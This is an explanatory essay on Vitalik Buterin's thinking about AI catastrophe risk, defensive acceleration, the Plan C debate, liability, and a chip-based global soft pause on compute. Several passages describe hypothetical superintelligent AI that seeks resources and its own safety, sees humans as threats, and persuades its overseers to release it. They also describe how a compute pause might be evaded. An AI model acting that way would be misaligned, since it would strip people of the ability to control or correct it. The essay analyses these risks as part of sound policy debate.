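# Vitalik Buterin on AI risk: defensive acceleration and a global pause on computing power

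## How likely does Buterin think an AI catastrophe is, and what does he conclude from it?

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls it. Roberts (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Buterin's long essays on technology and the future had spread his influence well beyond cryptocurrency. Buterin thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is serious but far from certain, and that the first response should be to speed up the technologies that protect people. In case that is not enough, he wants the world to be ready to cut its compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, for a year or two.

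Buterin set this out in two essays. He published the first, *My techno-optimism*, on 27 November 2023. The month before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which praised markets and technology and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Earlier in November, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive and taken him back within days. Much of the discussion of that dispute was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. In the second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin answered critics of the first and discussed regulation.

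Buterin's position lies between two camps. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wants technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who promotes it under the name "Beff Jezos", argued for it against Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The opposite camp wants to halt the development of more advanced AI now, by agreement or law, until someone can show that it is safe. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) speak for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction, and write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a long international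 slowdown with China.

Buterin takes something from both camps. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), remarked that the essay did not fit solely under "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, believed the essay was the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known account devoted to AI doom had ever shared with approval.

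### The number, and where it comes from

Buterin's p(doom), the probability he gives to AI killing nearly everyone or doing something about as bad, does not come from his essays. When he discusses extinction in the 2023 essay, he reproduces a chart of other people's estimates compiled by Rob Bensinger of MIRI and points out that quite a few exceed 25%.

Buterin gave his own figure on Twitter the same day as "around 0.1", or 10%. When Wiblin asked him about it in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, he said it had fallen slightly, to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". In August 2025, in a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the online programme *Doom Debates*, he put it at 12%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has given a similar figure, saying he would tell governments 10% over the next twenty years, though Bensinger and colleagues also quote him putting the risk at more than 50%.

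Buterin's estimate of the risk dipped in 2024 partly because he felt AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. He told 80,000 Hours that the earlier progress may have come from developers discovering that training a model was worth a billion dollars rather than a hundred, which could happen only once. He also saw some sign that companies were taking more care, though he wasn't convinced of it, and he was glad that worry about AI was no longer "an obscure nerd interest".

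The first of those reasons, that progress looked incremental, is weaker now. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares the chatbots of 2024 with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. (SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should leave and tell the public why.) Anyone who lowered their estimate because progress looked incremental should now raise it again, and his 2025 figure of 12% at least fits that pattern. But he attaches only "medium confidence" to everything in the 2026 essay, and calls anyone with more confidence than that about where AI is going "totally crazy". His figure is therefore better read as "roughly one in ten" than as a measurement.

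Buterin's 10% figure probably doesn't cover a permanent AI-run dictatorship, which he also fears. On Twitter he applied the figure to "existential risk", under the label "AI risk 1", and Wiblin asked him about "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction". If the figure does exclude dictatorship, it understates how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is.

Buterin is even less precise about timing. His 2025 essay considers timelines from about five years to about fifty. The fifty-year figure comes from the objection he found most compelling. As he presents it, his critics argue that the world could build all the defences he wants in half a century, but that human-level AI looks three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that. The five-year figure comes from what he calls the "least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence is perhaps five years away. He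 treats this as a case to plan for, not a forecast. By November 2026 he was describing two schools of thought, one that expects AI to remain for now a revolution on the scale of industrialisation, and one that thinks a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away.

### What he is afraid of

Buterin sees AI as a new type of mind with a serious chance of overtaking the human one. He compares its arrival to a few earlier events: the origin of life, multicellular life surpassing single cells, humans surpassing monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines outdid muscle. He thinks people who dismiss AI risk wrongly group AI with the printing press, contraception and the telephone, which each upset an existing order, drew opponents, and turned out well on balance. This kind of argument can't settle much, because its conclusion depends mostly on which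 comparisons one chooses. Buterin partly concedes this. He told 80,000 Hours that up to 2024 AI had "absolutely been a tool", and his case assumes that AI will continue to gain abilities once thought to be uniquely human.

A superintelligent AI could turn against people through instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, gathering resources and securing its own safety will almost always help it. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a foreseeable threat to the system's safety. The obvious remedy is to give it the goal of loving and protecting humans, but Buterin says nobody knows how to do this in a way that will survive the first unexpected situation. He considers the result worse than any other disaster, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave parts of civilisation able to rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave none.

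Buterin also worries about futures in which humanity survives. He asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which people live long, comfortable lives alongside vast AIs called Minds. He finds even these unappealing, because the Minds decide everything that matters and the humans run their errands. He thinks the world of *Star Trek*, where the crew still commands the computer, could last perhaps a decade, because civilisations that let their machines decide would outcompete those that insisted on human control. The machines might also persuade people to release them. He asks readers whether, as the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, they could eventually persuade the child to sign a paper freeing them. His guess is a strong yes. He therefore thinks that a world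 with superintelligence will drift towards keeping humans as pets unless somebody works to prevent it.

The remaining danger, which doesn't require a rogue AI, is that a small group could use AI to entrench its rule. Even a despot can't watch everyone, which leaves people some freedom, as in the Chinese proverb "The sky is high and the emperor is far away." AI could remove that limit. Buterin reasons that if OpenAI can serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500, or a board of five, might control a whole country with similar tools. Soldiers and officials who refuse orders have also been a check on rulers, and he credits such people with preventing nuclear wars and letting the Berlin Wall open. Robot armies would remove that check because they would not refuse orders. The end result is lock-in, a situation, such as a worldwide dictatorship, that nobody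 can undo.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that one group could get far ahead if growth speeds up as AI improves, because a small lead would then widen. If every developer's AI instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them would stay the same. In the worst case he describes, someone stumbles on a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, uses it to find all the other improvements first, and takes over everything.

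Buterin's fear of concentrated power separates him most clearly from the advocates of a halt. AI that nobody controls might kill everyone, but giving one powerful body all the control would create, in his words, "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He still holds this view. In his newest essay, he rejects any safety plan that relies on a single organisation's assurance that it can control superintelligence benevolently, as EconoTimes reported in *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

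### What delay costs

Buterin weighs these risks against the overall record of technology. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the long-term rise far exceeds the drops caused by the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. He told 80,000 Hours that Germany was a significantly better country to live in in 1955 than in 1930. He expects future gains to be larger. If biotechnology advances over the next 75 years as computing did over the last 75, ending ageing and most disease may seem no stranger than putting chips in everything would have seemed in 1945. Delaying that progress by even ten years would then lead to an enormous number of preventable deaths.

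Buterin suspects that many people no longer consider this downside. Shortly before the 2023 essay, he ran polls asking whether one body should monopolise a technology too dangerous for general use or everyone should wait ten years. On three platforms, with three different candidates for the monopolist, respondents voted overwhelmingly to wait. The result surprised him, and he cites it as a sign that opinion may have overcorrected.

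The life-expectancy chart shows less about a halt than it seems to, because it reflects the effects of technology as a whole, while a halt would stop one line of development and leave existing AI models in use. Buterin partly answers this by arguing that the sectors are so interconnected that slowing even one of them is risky. But the life-expectancy figures can't show how much medicine would lose if AI stayed at its present level.

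Buterin thinks one generation of technology often repairs the damage of the last, but only when people deliberately work towards that. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which public concern about the climate drew engineers and research money to them. Unlike Andreessen, he thinks the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction, so he does not draw the accelerationist conclusion from these examples.

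Buterin is also wary of the argument for doom. He calls it a speculative hypothesis and writes that "complex multi-step stories" deserve suspicion, though this one merits some worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Doubts about the individual steps of such an argument compound. Bensinger and colleagues build their case from four main claims: AI will not stop at the human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal. If, for illustration, the four are independent and equally probable, each must be nearly 99% likely for the probability of all four to be 95%. For that probability to be 10%, each need only be about 56% likely, so someone can think every claim more likely than not and still reach Buterin's estimate.

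### What a risk estimate settles, and what it doesn't

Wiblin, whose own estimate is close to Buterin's, called 10% "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". He argued that the benefits of faster AI would clearly outweigh a one-in-a-thousand risk, but that the present course would be crazy if the risk were one in two. Buterin agreed and compared the situation to COVID. He said nobody would have cared if COVID had been no worse than flu, and everyone would have agreed to close everything down at once if it had killed 45% of those infected. It fell in between, and people fought over which of the two it resembled. He also told 80,000 Hours that the people with the most correct views of COVID were those who stopped treating it as a one-dimensional problem.

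The same goes for a halt, as a calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative, not Buterin's. Let *p* be the risk estimate, *r* the share of that risk a halt would remove, and *c* the risk of lock-in it would add, since somebody has to be powerful enough to enforce it. If we count lock-in as exactly as bad as extinction, the net gain is *p* × *r* − *c*, so a halt is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *r*. If a halt would halve the risk, for example, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than 2*c*.

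| Risk estimate | Risk removed | Lock-in risk added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |
| 95% | 47.5 points | 5 points | 42.5 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |

At 95%, roughly the estimate of MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the halt is clearly the better choice. It would still be better if it removed only a tenth of the risk, because 9.5 points is more than 5. People with estimates that high can be relaxed about how well a halt would work and who would run it.

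If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the first version of the halt exactly breaks even. Small changes in Buterin's estimate therefore change the result. At his 2024 estimate of 8%, the halt raises overall risk by one percentage point, and at his 2025 estimate of 12%, it lowers overall risk by one point. If the halt adds 1 point of lock-in risk instead of 5, it lowers overall risk for anyone whose estimate is above 2%, including Buterin. The calculation leaves out the harm from delay, which would raise that threshold by an amount that depends on how one weighs lives lost to slower medical progress against the end of humanity.

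His estimate is therefore too high to fit with e/acc, but it doesn't rule out a halt. Two people who both say 10% can disagree about a halt because they differ on how much danger it would remove and how far they would trust whoever enforced it. Buterin has little trust in whoever would enforce a halt, so he looks first for protection that puts nobody in charge.

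## What is defensive acceleration, and why does he prefer it to a halt?

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is Buterin's programme for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He starts from the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack people compared with protecting them. A new technology can tip this balance either way. For example, a cheaper way to design viruses makes attacks easier, while cleaner indoor air makes people easier to protect.

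Buterin values easy defence both for the lives it saves and for its effect on politics. People who can protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. His examples of free societies are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where some peoples long lived outside any state. Mountains made both hard to invade. His opposite example is the open Eurasian steppe.

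A few examples can't establish a rule, and Afghanistan is a counterexample, since it is mountainous too. Buterin himself mentions medieval castles, which did little for freedom because they protected the lords who could afford them and helped those lords rule everyone else. The claim that defence favours freedom therefore holds only for defences that ordinary people can own or control, so defensive acceleration needs decentralization as well as defence.

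The idea of favouring some technologies over others is older than d/acc. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, call it differential technology development, and researchers at the University of Oxford set it out in 2022. Under this approach, society should promote technologies that favour defence and discourage those that favour attack, so that protection arrives before the danger. Buterin adds that the protection must not put anyone in charge. He admits that not every technology fits one of these categories. Nuclear weapons favour attack, but nuclear power, for instance, favours neither side.

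### Four kinds of defence

The 2023 essay divides defensive technology into four domains: physical, biological, cyber and information. Physical defence includes the infrastructure that keeps people alive in a crisis. Buterin thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he wants equipment that works without them. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war with Russia. Starlink is an awkward example for someone who wants to spread power, because a single company runs it.

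Biological defence is mainly about pandemics. In a story set in 2042, Buterin imagines a pocket air tester that can detect a new virus from a single breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester finds the virus nearby and stay at home if they test positive. Together with filtered indoor air, that ends the outbreak. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would normally infect four others and filtering halves that to two, the average falls to 0.8 when 60% of people pass the virus to nobody. The outbreak then shrinks without anyone forcing the other 40% to take precautions.

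Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, already funds some of this work: vaccines, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics. It requires the results to be open source.

Cyber defence deals with attacks where people easily agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. One tool is the trusted chip in a modern phone, which runs a small, separate operating system and can stay secure even if someone hacks the rest of the phone. Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree about who is misleading whom. Here Buterin likes Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on Twitter. It favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve of over those that are most popular, which makes it harder for one camp to take over.

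Buterin matches three of these domains to ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, which calls for cyber defence. It could release a super-plague, which calls for biological defence. Or it could persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for information defence.

D/acc projects are difficult to fund. Buterin concedes that avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary business models, and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He hopes new ways of funding public goods will help. In his own scheme, deep funding, human jurors compare small samples of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest.

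### What happens without each part

Buterin tests the programme by removing defence, decentralization and acceleration in turn. Without defence, it becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. That might prevent one group from ruling the world, but attacking would still be easier than defending. People would live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. It also would not stop AIs from pushing humanity aside.

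Without decentralization, some central authority has to keep everyone safe. In an extreme version that Buterin cites, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video for machines to check. He objects that the danger often comes from the central authority itself. He says that research funded by major governments may have caused the COVID pandemic, though this remains unproven. He also points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

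Buterin gives two reasons why slowing technology down can't be the only way to stay safe. First, delay does harm, above all by holding back medical progress. Second, whoever cheats gets ahead, and unless the world becomes totalitarian, somebody will find a deniable way to keep advancing. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it can't work forever.

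Both reasons are weaker against a halt to advanced AI than against a general slowdown. A halt would not affect most medical research, and it could be temporary. The argument about cheating is the stronger of the two, because a secret project could gain a large lead, but its strength depends on how easily others could detect such a project.

### One trusted builder, or many rivals?

Some people who fear AI want one trustworthy body to build superintelligence before anyone else. One proposal is a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC. Another is a "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing that makes the world safer and leaves humans in charge from then on. Buterin thinks that a successful consortium would become a minimal world government and that people don't trust any institution with that much power.

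Buterin's evidence is the 2023 polls in which respondents chose between an AI monopoly and a ten-year delay. The possible monopolists included companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. He acknowledges that each poll was small. A more serious problem is that the polls didn't include the option of letting many developers continue. They are therefore good evidence that respondents disliked monopoly, but not that they wanted a halt.

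Buterin then asked whether a ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than rules that leave it to a few licensed companies. He suggested a possible exception for biomedical AI and a requirement that any models still legal be open source. He didn't endorse the ban, but his question suggests that he finds a ban on everyone easier to accept than a restriction that leaves one group ahead.

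The usual alternative to a single builder is "polytheistic AI", where many companies build many AIs and none becomes dominant. Buterin doubts that this balance would last. In Ethereum, market forces alone weren't enough to prevent one program from running too much of the network, and people in the community worked hard to bring the share of the largest, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. If an AI more powerful than humans pulled ahead by improving itself, people couldn't step in to restore the balance. He asked 80,000 Hours whether competing AIs would really "stay within sight of each other". Even if they did, he thinks humans would end up as pets.

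### Merging with the machines

Buterin prefers to make AI an extension of human thinking, starting with tools that keep people involved throughout. For example, he favors image software in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft, while most image generators in 2023 took one instruction and did the rest. The Open Agency Architecture is a similar design in which separate components make plans, carry them out and interpret information, and people give feedback between the stages.

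He doesn't think hand-operated tools will be enough. Unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics chips, he expects someone will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks perhaps a thousand times faster than people do. He therefore sees brain-computer interfaces as the next step, because they could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and uploading minds to computers.

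One advantage of this plan over a halt is that it gives AI developers something to build, while the safety movement mostly tells them to stop. The plan also has dangers. Brain-computer interfaces can read and write a person's thoughts, and the rich might get the best ones, so Buterin wants open-source developers who care about security to lead the work. Timing is a bigger problem, because people can only keep up with AI this way if brain technology advances as fast as AI does.

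### The argument over Plan C

The idea of letting a trusted group go first returned in autumn 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Buterin has admired since his teens, published *Against SURA*. Alexander uses SURA to cover both employees quitting and warning the public, and companies and countries stopping on their own, even if they expect their rivals to continue.

Alexander thinks a worldwide halt, his Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance of survival then depends on Plan C, in which companies keep competing and the more careful ones try to make AI safe. If careful people and companies drop out, they weaken that fallback. He also thinks SURA could reduce the chance of a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects much of this but agrees that a halt is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes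 come through Plan C. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds the economic argument that monitoring and delay are costly and that a company needs a lead over its rivals to afford them.

In Plan C, as Buterin describes it, the careful companies race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to stop. They then concentrate on making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

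His main objection is moral, and he bases it on Alexander's earlier writing. The principle is that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did. Alexander once called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for good and bad people. Plan C does badly by that standard because any company that believes in its own goodness can use it to justify racing. Buterin suspects that in the average conflict both sides have good reason to think they are right. D/acc fits Alexander's older principle better because an air filter, for example, is much more useful for protecting people than for attacking them.

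*Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his practical objections to Plan C. If several companies followed it, each could come to see the others' faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat. The leader would have reason to keep more secrets and trust fewer people. Buterin also doubts that the gains would reach everyone, because national plans for sharing the wealth would give most people in other countries no legal claim to it.

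Alexander replied that he prefers a mutual pause that includes governments, or failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he sees no duty to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens builds its own militia to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward that militia or arrest it.

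The two sets of comparisons differ on whether victory for the better side would be safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company's superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and a careful company's carries 10%, and that a worldwide halt would remove the risk but could happen only if the careful company stopped first. Stopping then reduces the risk only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of bringing about the halt. If the careful company's risk is 25%, that chance must exceed only one in six. Alexander's case therefore depends heavily on careful companies being much safer than careless ones. Buterin doubts that they would stay careful in a race, and even if they did, he would still fear the power they would gain by winning.

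A company that stops alone also need not stop for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its research on more capable AI, move staff to safety and products, and resume training if others don't follow. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

Besides resigning and speaking out, Buterin suggests that worried employees could do work devoted entirely to social benefit or leave the field quietly, EconoTimes reported. For AI itself, he wants defensive tools to be widely available and sympathises with companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's trained parameters between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily hold them all. This conflicts with open release, because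 nobody can divide up control of a model that anyone can download. Open-weight models also help attackers, so the case for them depends on defenders gaining more.

### Can defence work against a superintelligence?

Buterin's examples of technology repairing its own damage, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, involve problems that lasted for years, so people had time to notice them and try again. Some readers of the 2023 essay objected that people may not get a second try if they fail with superintelligence.

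Buterin's fullest answer is *My response to AI 2027* (2025), about a widely read scenario in which the United States races China and AI kills everyone. He accepts much of the story for the sake of argument but challenges the ending. In a passage quoted in Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout*, he objects that the scenario has the leading AI improving rapidly while everyone else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading. A world that advanced should also be much better at detecting and resisting new diseases. Buterin concludes that an engineered plague is far from certain to succeed, and says the same about hacking and superhuman persuasion.

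The reply makes that ending less likely but doesn't remove the general danger. Critics answered that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can list in advance. Defenders would also need AIs they could trust. If the same training methods gave every advanced AI similar wrong goals, the defenders' AIs might help the attacker.

Defences also have to be put into use. *My response to AI 2027* concedes that many of the countermeasures may seem unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, but argues that the scenario's world has far greater powers than ours. Those powers help explain how people could invent the defences, but people would still have to install them in enough buildings and computers before an attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, agreed that a slower timeline would allow more defensive technology, so part of the disagreement is about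 how much time there is.

Computer security has the same difficulty. News of a software flaw helps attackers immediately, while a fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. AI can speed up the search for flaws more than it speeds up the installation of fixes. Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time, and his soft pause, a temporary cut in computing power, is meant to give them longer to develop.

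## How would his global soft pause on computing power work?

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that superintelligence may arrive decades before his defences are ready. They concluded that speeding up good technology isn't enough, and that governments must also slow down bad technology with strong rules that may upset powerful people. Buterin admits his 2023 essay offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In his 2025 essay, he asks what regulation he would support if AI were that dangerous and that close.

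His first choice is legal liability, which lets people sue for the harm AI does. He would support a soft pause only if someone convinced him that liability was too weak.

### Two cautions about regulation

Buterin first cautions that lawmakers tend to write rules for current technology. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety before release, and made developers liable if they took too little care. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and modified versions that cost over $10 million. Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called the bill a threat to open source, because even Llama 3, Meta's large open-weight model, probably fell below the threshold.

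He objects instead that the bill used training cost to measure danger. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained V3, a model about as good as the best then available, for $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, but even ten times as much would have been under the bill's threshold. OpenAI's o1 was also shifting costs from training a model to running it, and a threshold based on training cost doesn't count the cost of running a model.

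The second caution is that a government that passes a safety law will normally exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. Buterin thinks that if a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, a military will most likely be responsible, so the law would miss the developers he fears most. He points to the last half-century of biosecurity as evidence that militaries do frightening things and make mistakes, and to Ukraine and Gaza as evidence that their use of AI is advancing fast.

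### Why he would try liability first

Liability doesn't solve the military problem, as Buterin concedes, but it deals well with changing technology because a court can ask who caused the harm without knowing how much a model cost to train. The difficulty is deciding whom to hold responsible.

Buterin would start by making users pay for damage, because they decide exactly what an AI does. They would then want tools that follow their intentions closely. He calls such tools "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that a person steers from inside, and contrasts them with self-sustaining artificial minds, which are more likely to go rogue. Holding users responsible also gives companies less reason to spy on customers, keep their software secret or shut out whole regions of the world.

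The usual objection to making users liable is that many are poor or anonymous and couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company can pay, so companies would still compete to sell products that keep their customers from being sued. But he accepts that someone with more money must also be liable, who could be the deployer, which offers the AI as a service, or the developer, which built it.

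Open-weight models complicate both options, since a developer can't control what others do with a downloaded model. Buterin thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. More generally, he likes the idea of a "tax" on control. People would be free to build things they don't control, but if they kept control, they would have to use some of it, say 20%, for purposes that society sets.

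Buterin suggests holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI hacked a laboratory and used its machines to make a virus, the laboratory would be partly liable. Owners of computers and biological equipment would then have a reason to secure them, which would speed up work on the defences that d/acc needs. But Buterin doesn't want liability to apply everywhere, because fear of lawsuits also keeps small inventors out.

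Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion builds an AI with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. People who take extinction seriously therefore have good reason to want a stronger measure in reserve.

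### How the switch works

Buterin's soft pause would give the world the ability to cut its available compute by 90 to 99% for one to two years. He wants governments to prepare so that they can make the cut at a critical moment, rather than make it now.

A simple version would need a register of AI hardware and a way to verify where each machine is, both of which other people had already proposed. Governments would then know which machines to shut down and could notice if someone moved them to a secret site. However, they would still have to order each owner to comply, and they could exempt their own armies.

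Buterin's more advanced version builds the pause into the machines. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into all new industrial-scale hardware, meaning the AI machines in data centres, but not into consumer devices. Once a week, the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If all three signatures were present, the machine would run for another week.

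The chip needs signatures from all three bodies to keep the machines running, so any one body can stop them by refusing to sign. The bodies therefore don't have to agree on a pause in the middle of a crisis.

Each week's signatures would also be the same for every device, so signatures that kept one data centre running would work in every other. This is how Buterin would prevent military exemptions, though an army could still try to obtain the signatures in secret while everyone else went without. As an optional safeguard, the chip could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where the army's rivals could also read and use them. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

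A pause might begin on a Wednesday, when investigators find that an advanced AI has been breaking into laboratories and the non-military body announces that it won't sign for the following week. All three bodies signed on Monday, and those signatures are valid until Sunday night, so data centres around the world keep running. Operators have four days to save their work and move essential services to other computers. The next Monday only two signatures appear, so the chips' check fails and the machines shut down. This stops an army's data centre as well as a start-up's, but doesn't affect laptops and phones. If the third body signs a week later, everything restarts. To keep the pause going for a year, it would have to withhold its signature 52 weeks in a row.

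The weekly cycle gives operators some warning, but it also gives a dangerous AI up to seven days to act. The switch is therefore better suited to responding to early warning signs than to stopping an attack already under way.

When a critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it was daunting but thought other kinds of pause would be harder. According to a January 2025 report by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he reasoned that countries would make the key decisions before the dangerous period, and that anyone who cheated would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

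### Why 90 to 99%, and why for a year or two

The switch could only stop all the machines with the chip together, so the size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's compute had the chip. Buterin aims for a cut of 90 to 99% instead of 100% because he wants to avoid putting spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops, or forcing harsh measures on small countries. He also sees an advantage in the inconvenience of going online every week for a signature, because it would make consumers resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their own devices.

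A cut of that size would still be severe. Suppose a developer needs three months to train a model and keeps the same share of the remaining compute. Training would take two and a half years after a 90% cut, longer than the pause, and 25 years after a 99% cut. Buterin also thinks that if people had to fight a runaway AI, a 10- to 100-fold reduction in compute could easily decide whether the AI wins.

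Buterin considers compute a more durable target than training cost because AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations. DeepSeek's $6 million model counts against this argument, since it suggests that clever methods can replace a lot of hardware. He answers that compute matters most in the early versions of a new approach, before anyone has made it efficient. If the first superintelligence comes from a new approach, it will probably need a great deal of hardware, and a pause could stop it, though cheaper copies would be harder to stop.

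On the length of the pause, Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for that ratio, which assumes that a pause would frighten people into working hard. But the general point is reasonable, because governments and companies would have a deadline and a clear sign of danger. Members of the second of the two schools of thought that Buterin described in November 2026 also see a need for time, because they think even an AI that doesn't take over completely will soon create security and political problems that society needs much longer to adapt to.

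The switch would barely burden developers until someone used it. Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause temporary stopgaps with holes in them. His rule of thumb is that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The laptop would have no chip to stop it. If a dangerous AI first became possible in a data centre in 2030, controls on data centres would no longer contain it after about 2035, so the world would need working defences by then.

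### The same limits for everyone

Governments already use export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries. Buterin thinks these controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. They do not limit what the country imposing them can build.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would go further. As Buterin describes it, Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to sign an agreement limiting how many machines it may run. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. Both countries would have reason to cut corners on safety until the United States won, and then the United States could dictate terms to China. If the world has to limit anyone, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting countries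 to agree.

Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that countries may never agree, and that a leading country can at least bring about an agreement. This objection is serious because the soft pause needs rivals to cooperate before an emergency forces them to. But Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China accepting defeat peacefully.

In his 2026 essay, Buterin applied the same reasoning to Plan C, in which careful companies would pause among themselves. That pause would also come late, at a critical moment, but it would bind only the companies that had joined, possibly just one, and they would choose when it began and ended. Buterin considers Plan C and the openly nationalist call to win the race "basically the exact same thing" in practice, because in both cases people who trust themselves speed up to get ahead of people they don't trust.

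### The answer to Bernie Sanders

On 16 December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres. Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so. Sanders was worried about jobs and children's development, and he wanted to give democracy "a chance to catch up".

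Buterin's reply on X the next day was mixed, though *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2025) presented it as a rejection. *Vitalik* (Brenda, 2026) reproduces much of the post, which lists arguments for and against a moratorium, beginning with "slowdown gud". Buterin also welcomed a discussion about treating giant computing clusters differently from consumer hardware. But he thought companies could easily get around a moratorium, and that building a "pause button" for a more critical moment would be more useful.

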